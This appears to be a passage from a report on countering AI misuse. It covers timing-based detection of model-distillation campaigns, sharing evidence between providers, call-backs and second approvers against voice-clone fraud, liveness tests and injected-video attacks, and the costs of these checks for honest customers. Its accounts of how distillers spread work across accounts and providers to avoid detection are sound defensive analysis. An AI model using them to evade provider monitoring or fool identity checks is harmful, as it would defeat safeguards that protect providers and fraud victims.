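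Software that shares work among many accounts leaves patterns in when each account is busy, which gives providers evidence that doesn't depend on the questions asked. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), the provider already knew a fifth of a group's accounts and ranked all the others by how well their timing fitted the pattern. With 20 minutes of records, a member of the group ranked above an unrelated account 92% to 100% of the time for several types of software, and 64% to 81% of the time for others.

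These rankings covered at most about 3,000 accounts. A figure of 95% means that, on average, 5% of unrelated accounts rank above a member of the group. That is about 150 accounts out of 3,000, but about 500,000 out of 10 million. Timing is therefore more useful for extending an investigation into accounts that other evidence already connects than for searching a provider's whole customer base.

The method identified an ordinary company's pool of accounts perfectly, because a company that divides a queue of work among its accounts does the same thing as a distiller. As Khilar puts it, "Timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why." Some ways of distributing work leave no trace in the timing, but they can slow a distiller a lot where rate limits are tight. In one test, such a campaign ran at only 55% to 61% of its normal rate. Rate limits can therefore help detection even when they don't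 stop a campaign.

A provider could also slow down a group of suspected accounts at random times and see whether the work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also implicated honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

### Sharing evidence between companies

A distiller can divide its work among providers as well as accounts. Suppose it splits the ten linked accounts from the invented example evenly among five companies. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, each company would catch its two accounts about half the time at best, while a company that could see all ten would almost certainly detect the campaign.

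The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI says Chinese developers deliberately spread their campaigns in this way and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them. It makes three recommendations to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. The agencies suggest looking for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company.
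2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that their campaigns are worth less.
3. Share intelligence, and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models.

The signals in the first recommendation are easy to monitor and would probably catch a careless campaign like Alibaba's, but not a relay that uses each account lightly. The second recommendation has the same problems as other secretly altered answers. According to the advisory, the distillers also have sophisticated ways of checking the quality of what they collect, so some would notice the alterations.

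The third recommendation addresses a problem that no company can solve alone. Resellers often remove the information that would identify the original customer, so a model provider may see only the reseller. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also says that partners who had seen the same activity helped it identify some of the February campaigns. Nobody seems to have published how many campaigns such sharing has stopped.

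Sharing findings between companies can help with other harms too. Anthropic describes a network of more than 20 fake dating apps that used Claude to write messages, another model to suggest replies and a third to make profile pictures. Each request to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single provider saw the whole operation. Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies.

Companies that share indicators of misuse also spread mistakes. A flagged internet address or payment method may belong to an innocent customer, particularly if somebody has stolen it. If five companies act on one company's false alarm, that customer loses access to all of them and may not learn why.

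### Checks where the output has to work

Account controls do little against a single recording of a cloned voice, because the person who made it may have sent only one harmful request, leaving the provider no others to combine it with. But the recording still has to convince a bank, an employer or a relative, and they often know things that the model's provider doesn't. A bank, for example, knows which phone its customer uses and whether she has sent money to the recipient's account before.

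Checks by the recipient also work whichever model made the recording. The fraud against Fideuram shows how several such checks might help, though there seem to be few published measurements of how much AI-enabled fraud they prevent.

One control at the point of use is to end the call and ring the person back on a number already on file. The fraudster can control what the chairman of a bank hears on an incoming call, but even a perfect voice clone doesn't redirect calls to the real lawyer's number. The chairman knew the lawyer and could probably have reached him this way. A call-back fails if the number comes from the fraudulent message itself, or if a criminal has taken over the real number. People may also skip it, which is why fraudsters so often insist on urgency and secrecy.

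A second approver can stop a fraudulent payment even if the first has been deceived. Suppose a false story fools each of two people 20% of the time. It fools both only 4% of the time if they judge it independently, but 20% of the time if the second trusts the first. Fideuram's head of finance could have objected, but the fraudsters had already deceived him separately. A second approver should therefore have to make a check that the first did not, such as calling the supposed seller directly.

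In the Fideuram case, the Portuguese bank reported suspicious transfers, which is some evidence for checking the transaction as well as the person, and for delaying large payments to new recipients. Such delays also make some legitimate payments arrive late.

### Several factors in place of voice alone

A bank that identifies callers by voice can also require something a cloned voice doesn't supply, such as a code from an app on the customer's registered phone. Suppose a cloned voice passes the voice check half the time and the thief also has the phone in one case in 100. If the two are independent, the thief gets through in one of every 200 attempts on average.

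The BBC reporter was using her own registered phone, so her test showed only that the voice check had failed. That failure may be enough to let in a thief who has already stolen the phone, because the voice check was supposed to be the remaining protection.

A second authentication factor adds little if the same material defeats both. A video posted online may contain enough of a person's face and voice to imitate both. Banks also monitor how customers type and move through an app, but PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns of fraud that imitates a customer's voice without triggering these behavioural checks. The procedure for replacing a lost phone needs equal care, because if a caller can register a new phone by voice alone, the account is only as safe as the voice check.

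### Live people and injected video

A liveness test checks whether a real person is in front of the camera or microphone. Some tests look for signs of a screen, a printed photograph or a mask. Others require the person to do something unpredictable, such as turn their head or read out a random number, which rules out most old recordings.

These tests rely on the picture coming from the camera. In an injection attack, software sends the identity-checking app a false video in place of the camera's picture, so there is no screen or mask in front of the lens to detect. This matters for faces rebuilt from stolen templates because researchers tested those by feeding the images directly into recognition software, and a successful injection does much the same.

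To detect injection, the checker has to examine where the video came from as well as what it shows. An app can ask the phone for cryptographic evidence that its software is unmodified and that the picture came from the built-in camera. Like signed metadata on a photograph, this evidence is reliable only if nobody has stolen the keys. It is harder to obtain in a web browser or on an old phone, so strictly requiring it will turn away customers with older devices.

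The dating network is some evidence that live interaction still raises a fraudster's costs. Over two weeks in April 2026, it used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people. It also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, partly to make the live video calls that the personas could not. But those calls made the apps seem more authentic. A liveness test shows that a real person is present, so the checker still has to find out who that person is and whether they are being honest.

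Live video doesn't reliably stop even synthetic faces. In the Hong Kong fraud of 2024, a video meeting persuaded an employee who had been suspicious. A person judging a face on a screen is in a weaker position to spot a fake than software that can also check the device.

### Costs for honest people

Pooling evidence means keeping records of what people ask and comparing them across users. Some business customers pay for agreements under which the provider keeps no such records. Anthropic says that researchers linked to hostile states have avoided its controls in several ways, including by abusing these agreements, and argues that detecting misuse requires keeping some data. Customers may have good reasons to want these agreements, such as protecting medical records or legal advice. Evidence from the timing of questions is less intrusive because nobody has to read them, but it still shows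 when people work and with whom.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all kinds of violations between July and December 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, which is about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans. Neither percentage is the false alarm rate, because some wrongly banned people will have opened another account or moved to a competitor instead of appealing, and the reviewers may have rejected some valid appeals.

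Khilar cites a provider's statement that its classifiers ban distillation accounts, often within two hours, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. That rate would be good by the standards of the published detectors. But if it applied to each honest account in the invented example, the provider could still wrongly ban up to about 10,000 of them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, propose degrading a suspected account's outputs instead of blocking the account. They argue that this milder penalty would let providers search more aggressively, because a mistake would do less damage. But with the single-account rule in the example, about 87% of the people who got the worse outputs would be honest.

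Identity checks exclude some people. Anthropic does not accept digital driving licences, temporary paper documents or student cards. Someone waiting for a replacement passport may have no acceptable document, and many poorer people and refugees never have one. The checks also create a collection of face images and identity documents, and a leak would make identity fraud easier. Persona holds this data under a contract that limits its use, but TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to it.

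Checks at the point of use have similar drawbacks. A bank that gives up voice identification makes identification harder for customers who can't easily use an app. Someone who speaks through a clone of their own earlier voice might fail any test designed to reject synthetic speech. These customers need another way to identify themselves, such as visiting a branch, and that method needs protection too.

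### Open-weight models and willing recipients

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account for a provider to ban. Account controls therefore do little to stop determined voice cloners, or people who use downloaded software to make morphs, imitate styles or remove watermarks. The problem is much smaller for distillation, because a distiller who wants the abilities of a particular closed model needs that model's outputs, which have to pass through somebody's account at least once.

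Checks at the point of use, by contrast, work against a fraudster with an open-weight model because the recipient doesn't want to be deceived. When someone distills a provider's model, the recipient is the distiller, so nobody checks the training data on the provider's behalf. Once the answers have left the provider, the remaining options are mostly legal or physical, such as lawsuits and limits on advanced chips.

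Checks at the point of use can limit some of the harm from style imitation and the removal of ownership marks. A magazine can require a licence before it prints a photograph, and a publisher can ask an author where a manuscript came from. But someone who wants a free picture for their own wall, or a cheap novel in a familiar style, has no reason to check.

| Case | Control that fits best | Weakness that remains |
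|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice played to verification software | A second factor that no recording can supply, such as a registered phone | Stolen phones, and weak procedures for replacing a lost one |
| Cloned voice or forged style used to deceive a person | A call-back on a known number and a second approver who checks independently | Urgency, secrecy and staff who skip the check |
| Many-person samples and faces rebuilt from templates | Recent recognition software that the operator keeps private, liveness tests and detection of injected video | Older devices that can't prove where a video came from, and victims who can't change their faces |
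| Morphs | A photograph taken by a trusted attendant | Genuine passports that already contain a morph |
| Synthetic identity photos | Checks of the document with the authority that issued it, and a live selfie | People without documents, and little evidence of how many fakes get through |
| Style imitation sold openly | Licensing and clear labels | Open-weight models, and buyers who don't mind |
| Removal of ownership marks | Refusals by image services, and publishers who ask for a licence | Private use and downloaded software |
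| Removal or forgery of AI marks | Signed records for genuine material, and caution about what a mark or its absence proves | Most material has no signed record |
| Distillation | Linked accounts, rate limits and information shared between companies | Relays, resold transcripts and honest customers who look like distillers |
| Hidden traits in training data | Known sources for the data, and tests of the trained model | Traits that nobody thinks to test for |
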